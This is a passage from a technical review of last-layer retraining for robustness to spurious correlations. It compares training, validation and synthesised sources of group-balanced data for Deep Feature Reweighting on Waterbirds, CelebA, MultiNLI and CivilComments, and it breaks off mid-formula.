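# Where the Group-Balanced Data for Group-Robust Training Should Come From: Training Split, Validation Split or Synthesised Groups

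## Groups, worst-group accuracy and retraining on a balanced set

A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in a classifier's training data but is irrelevant to the true label. Neural networks readily learn such patterns. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, cite networks that learned to detect pneumonia from hospital-specific metal tokens in chest X-rays. Such a network can be accurate on average, because the pattern usually holds, but fail on the uncommon cases where it doesn't.

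A common repair is to train the network in the usual way and then refit only its last layer on a small set of examples in which the rare cases are as frequent as the common ones. This balanced set can come from data the network has already trained on, a part of the training data held out for the purpose, a separate validation set with extra labels, or a program that generates new examples. The choice affects how accurate the repaired network is and how much labelling is needed.

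### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

The standard example is an artificial dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting birds cut from photographs onto pictures of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, so the background, called the *spurious attribute*, nearly always predicts the class. A *group* is the set of images that share a class label and a value of the spurious attribute, so Waterbirds has four groups. Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the *minority groups*, and the smaller of them, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training images.

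*Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest test accuracy over all groups. For a classifier $f$ and a set of groups $\mathcal{G}$,

$$\text{WGA}(f)=\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\ \Pr\bigl(f(x)=y \mid (x,y)\ \text{belongs to}\ g\bigr).$$

A classifier that looked at nothing but the background would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95%, and its worst-group accuracy would be zero. Real networks are less extreme. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, by *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), the ordinary procedure that minimises the average loss over the training data. It reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% on the worst group. On the training images it got at least 99.9% of every group right, so the weakness shows only on new images. (The test images have a different mix of groups from the training images, so the average weights each group by its share of the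 training data.)

### The four benchmarks

Three other datasets appear alongside Waterbirds in most of this literature. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the network predicts whether a person is blond, and gender is the spurious attribute because few of the blond people are men. In MultiNLI, the network predicts whether the second sentence in a pair contradicts the first, follows from it, or does neither. The spurious attribute is a negation word ("nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing") in the second sentence. Only 7% of the training pairs contain one, but 76% of those pairs are contradictions. In CivilComments, the network classifies online comments as toxic or neutral, and the spurious attribute is a mention of an identity such as a religion, a race or a gender. This correlation is much weaker, as 58% of the toxic training comments mention an identity, against 38% of the neutral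 ones. Most experiments use a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet photos for the two image datasets, and the language model BERT for the two text datasets.

The counts below come from *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, 2023). The percentages are each group's share of its split.

| Dataset | Group | Training split | Validation split |
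|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | landbird, land | 3,498 (73.0%) | 467 (38.9%) |
| | landbird, water | 184 (3.8%) | 466 (38.9%) |
| | waterbird, land | 56 (1.2%) | 133 (11.1%) |
| | waterbird, water | 1,057 (22.0%) | 133 (11.1%) |
| CelebA | non-blond, female | 71,629 (44.0%) | 8,535 (43.0%) |
| | non-blond, male | 66,874 (41.1%) | 8,276 (41.7%) |
| | blond, female | 22,880 (14.1%) | 2,874 (14.5%) |
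| | blond, male | 1,387 (0.9%) | 182 (0.9%) |
| CivilComments | neutral, no identity | 148,186 (55.1%) | 25,159 (55.7%) |
| | neutral, identity | 90,337 (33.6%) | 14,966 (33.1%) |
| | toxic, no identity | 12,731 (4.7%) | 2,111 (4.7%) |
| | toxic, identity | 17,784 (6.6%) | 2,944 (6.5%) |
| MultiNLI | contradiction, no negation | 57,498 (27.9%) | 22,814 (27.7%) |
| | contradiction, negation | 11,158 (5.4%) | 4,634 (5.6%) |
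| | entailment, no negation | 67,376 (32.7%) | 26,949 (32.7%) |
| | entailment, negation | 1,521 (0.7%) | 613 (0.7%) |
| | neither, no negation | 66,630 (32.3%) | 26,655 (32.3%) |
| | neither, negation | 1,992 (1.0%) | 797 (1.0%) |

Some papers swap the Waterbirds rows. Kirichenko and colleagues label the 3,498 images as waterbirds on water, and *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) describes the 56 images as landbirds on water. Sagawa and colleagues, who built the dataset, say the 56 are waterbirds on land.

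In the Waterbirds validation split, half the birds in each class are on land and half are on water. Sagawa and colleagues balanced it this way because a random split would have held too few birds from the minority groups to measure accuracy on them, and they could do so because they were making the images themselves. They warn that a validation set in ordinary use would be as skewed as the training data. The other three validation splits do closely match their training data, with each group's share within about one percentage point of its share in training.

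Training on Waterbirds validation data therefore gives a better mix of groups even without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues measured the effect by adding half of the validation split to the training data and running ordinary ERM on the combined set. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 72.4% to 81.6%. On CelebA, where the added images had the same skew as the original ones, it rose from 44.1% to 44.5%.

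CivilComments exists in two versions, whose worst-group accuracies are not directly comparable. The table shows the version with four groups, which merges all the identities into a single attribute. The other version keeps eight identities separate, and its worst-group accuracy is the lowest over 16 overlapping groups. Last-layer retraining on balanced data scores 70.1% in Kirichenko and colleagues' experiments with 16 groups and 81.8% in LaBonte and colleagues' experiments with four. The smallest group is also not always the hardest. In the four-group version, ERM networks do worst on toxic comments that mention an identity, although toxic comments that mention none are rarer.

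### Deep Feature Reweighting

A classifying network has two parts. The *feature extractor*, which is everything except the last layer, turns an input into a list of numbers called features. The last layer is linear, so it computes a score for each class by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. If a network misclassifies waterbirds in a forest, either the extractor never learned what waterbirds look like, or it did but the last layer puts too much weight on background features.

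Kirichenko and colleagues found that low worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds comes mostly from the last layer, because the earlier layers already encode the information about the bird. They trained a ResNet-50 on a version of the dataset with the usual 95% correlation between bird type and background, and it got 73.8% worst-group accuracy. The same network scored 93.7% on the same test birds against a plain grey background, not much below the 95.5% of a network trained on grey-background images.

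Their fix, *Deep Feature Reweighting* (DFR), follows from this. They first train a model with plain ERM on the training split, without balancing and with only class labels. They then discard the last layer and freeze the feature extractor. They run each example in the *reweighting set* (the data for refitting the last layer, whatever its source) through the extractor once and save its features, which for a ResNet-50 are 2,048 numbers. They rescale every feature to have mean zero and standard deviation one over the reweighting set.

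Next comes the balancing. They keep every example of the smallest group and draw an equal number at random from each of the others. On this balanced subset they fit a new last layer by regularised logistic regression. With two classes coded as $y_i=\pm1$ and rescaled features $z_i$, that means solving

$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\bigl(1+e^{-y_i(w^\top z_i+b)}\bigr)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1 .$$

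The first term penalises wrong or low-confidence predictions. The second is an $\ell_1$ penalty, which pushes many of the weights to exactly zero, so the new layer ignores unhelpful features. This matters on Waterbirds, where the layer is fitted to about 500 examples with 2,048 features each. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy falls from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA.

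A random draw leaves out most of the examples in the larger groups, so they repeat the draw and the fit ten times and average the ten sets of weights into a single linear layer. On CelebA, one fit gives about 85% and the average of three gives 88.6%, while averaging more adds little. The only setting left to tune is the penalty strength $\lambda$. When the reweighting set is the validation split, they fit on one half of it, choose the $\lambda$ with the best worst-group accuracy on the other half, and then refit on the whole split.

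DFR can only reweight features the network has already learned. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained the ResNet-50 without ImageNet pretraining, DFR reached 53.9% on Waterbirds, which has fewer than 5,000 training images, but 85.0% on the much larger CelebA.

Later papers use the name DFR for procedures that differ in detail. LaBonte and colleagues fit the last layer by gradient descent with a fixed $\ell_2$ penalty (on the squared size of the weights), draw balanced batches instead of balanced subsets, and use only half of the validation split for fitting. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) examines the rescaling step. It shows that a linear layer with an $\ell_2$ penalty favours directions in which the features vary a lot, and that spurious attributes tend to lie along such directions. Rescaling features one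 at a time leaves the correlations between them in place. The paper finds that whitening, which also removes these correlations, can improve DFR.

### Subsetting, upsampling and upweighting

There are several ways to balance groups. *Subsetting* keeps all of the smallest group and randomly discards examples from the others until they match it in size. *Upsampling* keeps all the data and draws training batches so that every group appears equally often. *Upweighting* also keeps all the data, but scales up the loss on examples from the smaller groups to compensate for their rarity. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) use these terms in *The Group Robustness is in the Details* and note that other papers name the techniques differently. Idrissi and colleagues, for instance, call subsetting "subsampling" and upsampling "reweighting".

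Each technique works on classes as well as groups. *Class balancing* needs no group labels, but it does not balance the groups within each class. A class-balanced subset of the Waterbirds training split has 1,113 landbirds and 1,113 waterbirds, but only 56 of the waterbirds are on land.

Upsampling and upweighting are equivalent on average. Subsetting can behave quite differently from both, because it doesn't repeatedly show the network the same few rare examples. It is less clear how much this matters when only the last layer is retrained. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on the CelebA validation split with group-balanced sampling and got 67.7%, against 88.3% for DFR with its subsets, and concluded that subsetting is essential. But their two procedures also differed in the penalty, the optimiser and the averaging. When LaBonte and colleagues held those fixed in 2023, sampling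 gave 87.0% on CelebA and subsetting 88.1%, so most of the 20-point gap probably came from the other differences.

Subsetting does set a hard limit on size. As the formal definition in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) makes plain, every group shrinks to the size of the smallest, so a balanced subset has

$$n_{\text{balanced}} = |\mathcal{G}|\times\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}} n_g$$

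examples, where $n_g$ is the size of group $g$. For Waterbirds the training split allows 4 × 56 = 224 images and the validation split 4 × 133 = 532. For CelebA the order reverses: 4 × 1,387 = 5,548 images from the training split and 4 × 182 = 728 from the validation split. MultiNLI allows 9,126 training pairs or 3,678 validation pairs, and CivilComments, in its four-group version, 50,924 training comments or 8,444 validation comments.

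Switching from training data to validation data therefore changes both the size of the balanced set and whether the network has seen the images before. The validation split supplies new images on both benchmarks, but compared with the training split, it supplies more than twice as many balanced images on Waterbirds and fewer than a seventh as many on CelebA. Set size might therefore explain better results with validation data on Waterbirds, but not on CelebA.

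### Where the balanced set can come from, and what it costs in labels

The balanced set can come from four sources. Reusing the training split needs the least data, but it means refitting the last layer on examples that the feature extractor has already seen. A *held-out slice* is a part of the training split that the extractor never trains on. It has the same skew as the rest of the split, and holding it out leaves the extractor with fewer examples. The validation split is also unseen, and in these benchmarks it comes with group labels. The fourth source is generated examples of groups that are rare in the data or missing from it. Waterbirds is a small demonstration of this, because its images are made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, so each image's group is known without labelling. Kirichenko and colleagues found that data the extractor had not seen worked better than reused training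 data, though the reasons are still in dispute.

A "held-out set" can come from either the training split or the validation split. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) follow what they call common practice and hold out 20% of the training data for Waterbirds, but half of the validation split for the other three datasets.

The sources also differ in the labels they need. All of the procedures below use class labels on the training data. Group labels, which annotate the spurious attribute, can be used on the training split, in *model selection* (choosing settings or a stopping point), and in fitting the weights.

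| Procedure | Class labels | Group labels on training data | Group labels for model selection | Group labels for fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | yes | no | optional | no |
| Group DRO | yes | yes, on every example | yes | yes, for the whole network |
| DFR on the training split | yes | yes | yes | yes, for the last layer |
| DFR on the validation split | yes | no | yes | yes, for the last layer |
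| Class-balanced retraining on a held-out slice | yes | no | optional | no |

Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) is the usual baseline for the other methods and needs the most labels. Sagawa and colleagues replace the average loss with the loss on the worst group, $\min_\theta \max_g \mathbb{E}_{g}[\ell(\theta;(x,y))]$, where $\theta$ stands for all of the network's weights and $\ell$ for the loss. During training, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises it when that group's loss is high, and scales each example's update by its group's weight. This requires a group label for every training example. Group DRO also needs strong regularisation, because a network that fits all of its training data perfectly has no worst group left to improve. On CelebA, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% with standard settings, the same as ERM, and 86.7% with a much larger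 $\ell_2$ penalty. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) still lists it as using group labels on both training and validation data, with worst-group accuracies of 90.6% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA.

Model selection is the use of group labels that is easiest to overlook. Idrissi and colleagues compared seven methods, four of which use no group labels in training, and chose each method's settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on the validation split. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy over the four benchmarks fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. Even plain ERM benefits from selection by worst-group accuracy. Their ERM baseline reaches 79.7% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, while the ERM networks of Kirichenko and colleagues, trained for a fixed number of epochs, reach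 46.9%. A good part of an apparent difference between methods can therefore come from whether group labels were used to choose the model. Few procedures avoid group labels at every stage. Two that do are the 2023 held-out slice experiments of LaBonte and colleagues, who tuned nothing in them, and whitening, as Holstege and colleagues present it.

Building a reweighting set can require many more group labels than the set has images. On the CelebA validation split, DFR fits each last layer to 728 images, 182 from each group. Even with class labels available, an annotator would have to check all 3,056 blond validation images to find the 182 men, then roughly 400 non-blond ones to collect 182 of each gender. That is about 3,500 group labels, still a small fraction of the 162,770 that group DRO needs for its training split.

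## Reused training data against fresh validation data: the Deep Feature Reweighting experiments

An appendix to the 2022 paper that introduced Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) contains the most direct comparison of sources for the balanced set. Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer on a group-balanced subset of either the training split, which the feature extractor had already trained on, or the validation split. In another version, they removed the minority groups from the feature extractor's training data and used them only to refit the last layer.

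The table gives worst-group accuracy followed by mean accuracy, in per cent, averaged over five runs. Mean accuracy weights each group by its share of the training data. The CivilComments results use the version with 16 overlapping groups.

| Procedure | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9 / 98.1 | 46.9 / 95.3 | 65.9 / 82.8 | 55.6 / 92.1 |
| DFR on reused training data | 90.2 / 97.0 | 80.7 / 90.6 | 71.5 / 82.5 | 58.0 / 92.0 |
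| DFR on validation data | 92.9 / 94.2 | 88.3 / 91.3 | 74.7 / 82.1 | 70.1 / 87.2 |
| ERM without minority groups | 31.9 / 96.0 | 21.7 / 95.2 | 66.0 / 82.5 | 8.4 / 73.8 |
| DFR on training data, extractor trained without minority groups | 89.9 / 94.3 | 89.0 / 91.6 | 73.0 / 82.2 | 66.5 / 85.9 |

Validation data gave higher worst-group accuracy than reused training data on every dataset, by 2.7 points on Waterbirds, 7.6 on CelebA, 3.2 on MultiNLI and 12.1 on CivilComments. Each gap is larger than the standard deviation between runs. Reusing training data was still much better than no retraining on the two image datasets, where it gave more than 80% of the improvement from validation data. It gave 64% of that improvement on MultiNLI and only 17% on CivilComments.

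The mean accuracies show what each version gave up. On Waterbirds, reuse kept the mean at 97.0%, while validation data lowered it to 94.2%, so the 2.7 points gained on the worst group cost about as much on average. On CivilComments, the layer refitted on reused data scored almost the same as the original ERM layer on both measures. On CelebA, validation data did better on both. (Another table in the paper gives lower CelebA means for the same two procedures, 85.4% and 89.6%, with the same worst-group accuracies.)

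Kirichenko and colleagues tried seven strengths of the $\ell_1$ penalty for both versions. For the reused subset, they also tried giving one class up to 1,000 times the weight of the other, and chose the best combination by worst-group accuracy on the validation split. This extra tuning could only have helped reuse, so it can't explain why reuse did worse. Reuse also saved no labels in this experiment, because it needed group labels on the training split to build the balanced subset and on the validation split for the tuning.

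A simpler pair of runs in the same paper applied the same method to both data sources, using group-balanced batches instead of balanced subsets. Reused training data gave 76.5% on Waterbirds, barely better than ERM, and 56.1% on CelebA. Validation data gave 89.2% and 67.7%. When the batches balanced only the classes, reused training data gave 74.5% on Waterbirds and 52.9% on CelebA.

### Why reused examples make a poor reweighting set

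Kirichenko and colleagues explain the gap by a shift in the features. Take an image $\hat{x}$ from a minority group in the reweighting set and an image $x$ from the same group in the test set. If the extractor $f$ trained on neither of them, the two are independent draws from one distribution, and so are their features:

$$f \text{ independent of } \hat{x} \text{ and } x \;\Longrightarrow\; f(\hat{x}) \overset{d}{=} f(x).$$

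A last layer fitted to such features will receive the same kind of features at test time. If $f$ did train on $\hat{x}$, its weights depend on that image, and the new layer can be fitted to features with a different distribution from those it receives at test time.

The ERM network of Sagawa and colleagues suggests how this might happen. It was almost perfect on every training group but not on new images. An extractor like that already represents the 56 training images of waterbirds on land so that a linear layer can easily classify them as waterbirds. A new layer fitted to those 56 images can classify them all correctly and still rely on the background, because nothing in the data penalises it for doing so. This would also explain why refitting on reused data changed almost nothing on CivilComments.

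The direct evidence for the shift comes from plots in which Kirichenko and colleagues projected the 2,048 Waterbirds features onto the two directions in which the reweighting set varies most. The minority groups in the reweighting set overlap with those in the test set when the reweighting set comes from validation data, but lie visibly apart from them when it comes from reused training data. The plots cover only two dimensions of one dataset and don't measure how much the shift reduces accuracy.

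### An extractor trained without the minority groups

The version without minority groups is a better test of the explanation. On Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues removed the 240 images of landbirds on water or waterbirds on land before training the extractor. On CelebA they removed the 1,387 blond men. On CivilComments they removed neutral comments that mention an identity and toxic comments that mention none. These two groups are not rare, since together they make up 38% of the training split.

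The resulting ERM networks had far lower worst-group accuracy than ordinary ones on three of the datasets, with 31.9% on Waterbirds, 21.7% on CelebA and 8.4% on CivilComments, but accuracy hardly changed on MultiNLI. The researchers then refitted the last layer on a balanced subset of the full training split, including the minority examples that the extractor had not trained on. Worst-group accuracy rose to 89.9% on Waterbirds, 89.0% on CelebA, 73.0% on MultiNLI and 66.5% on CivilComments. The CelebA figure is about the same as the 88.9% that the paper lists for group DRO, which uses the same training and validation labels.

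This version outperforms the reused subset on three of the four datasets in the paper's results, although the paper claims all four. On Waterbirds, the reused subset scored 90.2% and the version without minority groups 89.9%, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. The paper plots the feature shift only for Waterbirds, where removing it brought no gain.

This version has an advantage over the comparison with validation data because only the extractor's training data changes. The balanced subset comes from the training split both times and has the same size. The table below shows both comparisons, along with LaBonte and colleagues' counts for the smallest group in each split. The CivilComments counts are for the version of the dataset with four groups, but the accuracies are for the version with 16.

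| Dataset | Smallest group, training split | Smallest group, validation split | Gain from validation data over reuse | Gain from leaving minority groups out of the extractor's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 | 133 | +2.7 | −0.3 |
| CelebA | 1,387 | 182 | +7.6 | +8.3 |
| MultiNLI | 1,521 | 613 | +3.2 | +1.5 |
| CivilComments | 12,731 | 2,111 | +12.1 | +8.5 |

Validation data did better than reused training data on CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, even though its smallest group was between an eighth and two fifths the size of the training data's smallest group, so a larger balanced set cannot explain the advantage. Leaving the minority groups out of the extractor's training also helped on all three. These results are good evidence that unseen examples are more useful than reused ones on these datasets.

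On Waterbirds, fresh minority images brought no improvement when the balanced sets were the same size. The validation split allows a larger balanced set, which is therefore the likelier cause of the 2.7-point gain. However, removing 240 images may have made the extractor slightly worse and hidden a benefit from freshness.

The same version shows that only part of the reweighting set needs to be fresh. The extractor had already trained on its majority examples, but it still came within four points of validation data on every dataset. Someone with group labels on the training split could therefore hold out only the rare examples. Group balance can't explain any of these gaps, since all the reweighting sets compared were balanced. However, Hill and colleagues later concluded that better group balance explains most of the success of last-layer retraining on held-out data.

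Kirichenko and colleagues recommend collecting a group-balanced validation set and using it both to tune the penalty and to refit the layer.

### How much the other choices matter

Several other choices affect DFR as much as the data source does. This matters most on Waterbirds, where the gap between sources is small. Removing the $\ell_1$ penalty there lowered performance by about five points, nearly twice that gap. DFR may depend on the penalty even more with the balanced training subset, because it is less than half the size of the validation one, but the paper reports the effect of removing the penalty only for validation data.

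The same is true of repeated subsampling. Averaging three fits instead of using one, again with validation data, raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA by more than three points, nearly half the gap between the data sources on that dataset.

The settings for training the extractor matter too. Kirichenko and colleagues tried eight combinations of learning rate, weight decay, batch size and data augmentation on Waterbirds. The ERM networks' worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%, and after DFR on validation data it ranged from 88.0% to 93.1%. DFR thus greatly improved even a very poor ERM network, but the five-point range that remained is wider than the 2.7-point gap between the two data sources. On CelebA, four combinations gave between 85.6% and 88.3%, a much narrower range than the 7.6-point gap between the sources there.

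Pretraining changes the gap between reused training data and validation data. Without ImageNet pretraining, reused training data gave 45.4% on Waterbirds and validation data gave 53.9%. On CelebA the figures were 83.4% and 85.0%, so the advantage of validation data shrank from 7.6 points with pretraining to 1.6 points without it, less than the variation between runs. How much reusing training data hurts performance therefore depends on how the extractor learned its features as well as on the dataset.

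Kirichenko and colleagues also skipped the training split and refitted the last layer of a network trained on ImageNet using balanced validation data. This gave 88.7% on Waterbirds but only 73.1% on CelebA.

Finally, they retrained more of the network on the balanced validation set. In the first four rows the retrained layers start from random weights.

| Part retrained on balanced validation data | Waterbirds | CelebA |
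|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.1% | 88.3% |
| Last two layers | 93.1% | 87.2% |
| Last block of layers | 90.7% | 83.0% |
| Whole network, from random weights | 35.6% | 77.8% |
| Whole network, from ImageNet weights | 89.3% | 84.4% |

Retraining more than the last two layers reduced performance. A few hundred balanced images are enough to reweight existing features but too few to learn good new ones.

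### Whether the frozen features are good enough

A better reweighting set may not help much if the extractor doesn't represent the bird, the lesion or the meaning of a sentence separately from the spurious attribute. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) raised this objection in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* after applying DFR to photographs of skin lesions.

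The network had to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign. Nearly half of the benign images show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, but none of the malignant images do. The researchers therefore created the missing fourth group, malignant images with patches, by pasting patches onto 60 malignant images for the validation set and 479 for the test set. The balanced validation set had 60 images in each group. They trained a ResNet-50 and averaged the results over five runs.

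| Group | ERM | DFR on validation data |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Average | 90.1% | 87.4% |

Le and colleagues define the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy under ERM. DFR raised that group's accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8%, but a different group had the lowest accuracy after retraining. Under the usual definition, which takes each model's lowest group accuracy, the improvement is from 64.4% to 77.7%.

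The table also gives some reason to doubt that the patch was the main problem. The ERM network did equally badly on malignant images with and without the patch. Only 12% of the training images were malignant, and that shortage may explain the low accuracy better. After DFR, the network classified patched images more accurately than unpatched ones in both classes. All the patched malignant images were made by pasting in a patch, so the new layer may have learned to recognise traces of the pasting.

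In the refitted layer, DFR had set 96% of the weights to zero on the skin images and 65% on Waterbirds. The researchers then mapped the image regions that activated individual features. Some features responded only to patches, and DFR had dropped these. Others responded only to lesions, and others responded to the patch if there was one and to the lesion if there wasn't. DFR kept some of these mixed features, and in some images the patch still influenced the retrained network's output.

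This evidence is mostly qualitative, consisting of selected images and features without a count of how many features were mixed. Le and colleagues caution that the result may not extend to other datasets and that the activation maps may be inaccurate. They also leave open whether the fault lies in the extractor or in the use of logistic regression to select features.

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured the mixing directly. They made images by joining a handwritten digit to a photograph. The label was the class of the photograph, and the digit was the spurious attribute. They then swapped one half of an image for the corresponding half of another and recorded how much the network's output changed. Writing $E_{\text{core}}$ for the change from swapping the photograph and $E_{\text{spu}}$ for the change from swapping the digit, they computed

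$$\text{core effect}=\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{E_{\text{core}}(x)}{E_{\text{core}}(x)+E_{\text{spu}}(x)}\right]\times 100\%.$$

A network trained on images without the correlation scored 95.6%, while an ERM network trained with it scored 69.9%. DFR raised the ERM network's score to 81.6%, closing a little under half of the gap. Also retraining the last convolutional layer raised it to 85.7%.

Chew and Wang trace the problem to a step just before the last layer. A convolutional network computes each feature at many positions in the image, then averages the values into a single number. In their network, a typical feature responded to the digit in one place and to the photograph in another, and the averaging merged the two responses. They replaced the plain average with a weighted one and used a small attention module to compute the weights from the image. Training this module and the last layer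 together on the balanced set raised the core effect to 95.2%.

The gains in accuracy were smaller. The new pooling improved on DFR by 1.2 to 4.0 points on six image datasets, and by 1.3 on Waterbirds. These accuracies cover all the groups that break the correlation and come from a ResNet-18 without pretraining, so they aren't comparable with the worst-group accuracies above. The method brought no clear gain on coloured digits, where the shape and the colour occupy the same pixels. The explanation applies only to networks that average over positions, so it doesn't cover the BERT results.

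Useful information could also be lost earlier in the network. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore drew features for the new linear layer from every layer of a ResNet-50. After training the network with ERM, they fitted a linear layer to all the features on balanced data, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features towards zero. They kept only the features with the largest weights and fitted a fresh linear layer to those.

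| Dataset | DFR | All-layer version |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0% | 88.6% |
| Waterbirds | 92.8% | 90.9% |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 67.3% | 69.7% |

These results only weakly support using more layers. On CelebA the all-layer version scored 2.6 points above its DFR baseline, but that baseline was 2.3 points below the one Kirichenko and colleagues reported. On HAM10000 the gain of 2.4 points is about the size of the variation between runs, and on Waterbirds accuracy fell. Most of the selected features came from the later layers anyway. Hameed and colleagues also report, without figures, that balanced data helped only when the network had not already trained on it. This agrees with the comparison between reused and fresh data.

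### How ERM features compare with those of group DRO

The main evidence in favour of ERM features comes from a larger study by an overlapping group of researchers, *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022). They trained networks with several methods, then used DFR to compare the learned features by refitting each network's last layer on balanced validation data. If group DRO learns better features than ERM, it should still perform better after both last layers are refitted.

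They added two datasets to the usual four. In one, the network identifies land use in satellite images, and the groups are regions of the world. In the other, it detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and the spurious attribute is a chest drain, which treats the condition. The X-ray scores are areas under the ROC curve (the probability that the network ranks a sick patient above a healthy one) for the worse of the two groups of sick patients, rather than accuracies. Group DRO could not run on the X-rays because the training images have no group labels. The group DRO networks below used early stopping.

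| Dataset | ERM | ERM + DFR | Group DRO | Group DRO + DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.9 | 91.1 | 90.7 | 89.9 |
| CelebA | 44.0 | 89.4 | 90.6 | 91.1 |
| MultiNLI | 67.5 | 72.6 | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| CivilComments (four groups) | 61.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 | 77.3 |
| Satellite images | 31.4 | 41.6 | 33.1 | 42.5 |
| Chest X-rays | 68.8 | 71.6 | – | – |

Before last-layer retraining, group DRO was 22 points ahead of ERM on Waterbirds and 47 points ahead on CelebA. After retraining, the two were within two points on all five datasets, and ERM was ahead on two of them. Group DRO's advantage therefore comes almost entirely from its last layer. This strongly supports using group labels to train only the last layer rather than the whole network.

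The study does not refute Le and colleagues, however. It shows that ERM features are about as good as group DRO features, but both could be flawed. A network can also classify every group well while its output depends partly on the spurious attribute. Izmailov and colleagues found that a linear layer could predict the background from Waterbirds features with a worst-group accuracy of about 91%. ERM features therefore still encode the background, and the last layer has to ignore it.

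Changing the network can improve the features. On MultiNLI, replacing the base version of BERT with DeBERTa-Large, a newer language model, raised worst-group accuracy after DFR from 73.8% to 84.8%. This 11-point gain is more than three times what Kirichenko and colleagues got on MultiNLI by switching from reused training data to validation data. On CelebA, the data source mattered more than the network. The best network that Izmailov and colleagues trained reached 92.2%, less than three points above their ResNet-50, while the gap between the two data sources was 7.6 points.

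Waterbirds is a poor test of what an extractor learns from skewed data. ConvNext Large, a bigger image network, scored 94.0% after DFR without any training on Waterbirds images and 94.3% with it. Its pretraining data already included many of the bird species as classes, and Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning. The extractor trained without minority groups scored 89.9% on Waterbirds, but most of that result probably comes from pretraining, because an ImageNet network with no Waterbirds training scored 88.7%. The extractor's 89.0% on CelebA is more informative, because ImageNet features alone gave only 73.1% there. Training on the target dataset also mattered on MultiNLI, where a base BERT scored 37.4% after DFR without it and 73.8% with it.

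Validation data can also be a better source simply because it resembles the test data more closely, whatever its groups and whether or not the extractor has trained on it. In the satellite dataset, the training images date from before 2016, while the validation and test images date from 2016 and 2017. DFR on validation data improved even the group DRO network by more than nine points there, but on the other four datasets it changed group DRO's score by less than one point or lowered it. Izmailov and colleagues attribute the improvement to the new layer adapting to the later images.

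DFR could not be used in its usual form on the chest X-rays, because the data have no labelled examples of healthy patients with a chest drain and so lack a complete set of groups to balance. Izmailov and colleagues got their best results by fitting the last layer to all the validation images without balancing, which raised the score by less than three points.

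## Labelling groups in only part of the data: Spread Spurious Attribute and classifier retraining on independent splits

Two methods from 2022 are designed to make better use of a limited number of group labels. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Spread Spurious Attribute*, use a group-labelled validation split to predict the group of every example in the training split. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, train the features on one set of examples and retrain the last layer on a separate, group-labelled set. Their method is closely related to DFR, which was developed at the same time. A journal version of their paper followed in 2023.

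### Spreading labels from the validation split to the training split

Spread Spurious Attribute starts by training a second network to predict the spurious attribute, such as the background in a photo of a bird. It trains this network on half of the group-labelled validation examples and uses the other half to choose the network's settings.

The predictor also learns from the training split, which has class labels only, by *pseudo-labelling*. When it is confident about an unlabelled example, its own prediction serves as the label. If $\hat p(a\mid x)$ is the predicted probability of attribute $a$ and $\hat a(x)$ is the most probable attribute, the loss is

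$$\underbrace{\mathrm{CE}\bigl(\hat p(\cdot\mid x),a\bigr)}_{\text{labelled examples}}+\underbrace{\mathbf 1\bigl\{\max_{a}\hat p(a\mid x)\ge\tau_{g}\bigr\}\,\mathrm{CE}\bigl(\hat p(\cdot\mid x),\hat a(x)\bigr)}_{\text{unlabelled examples}},$$

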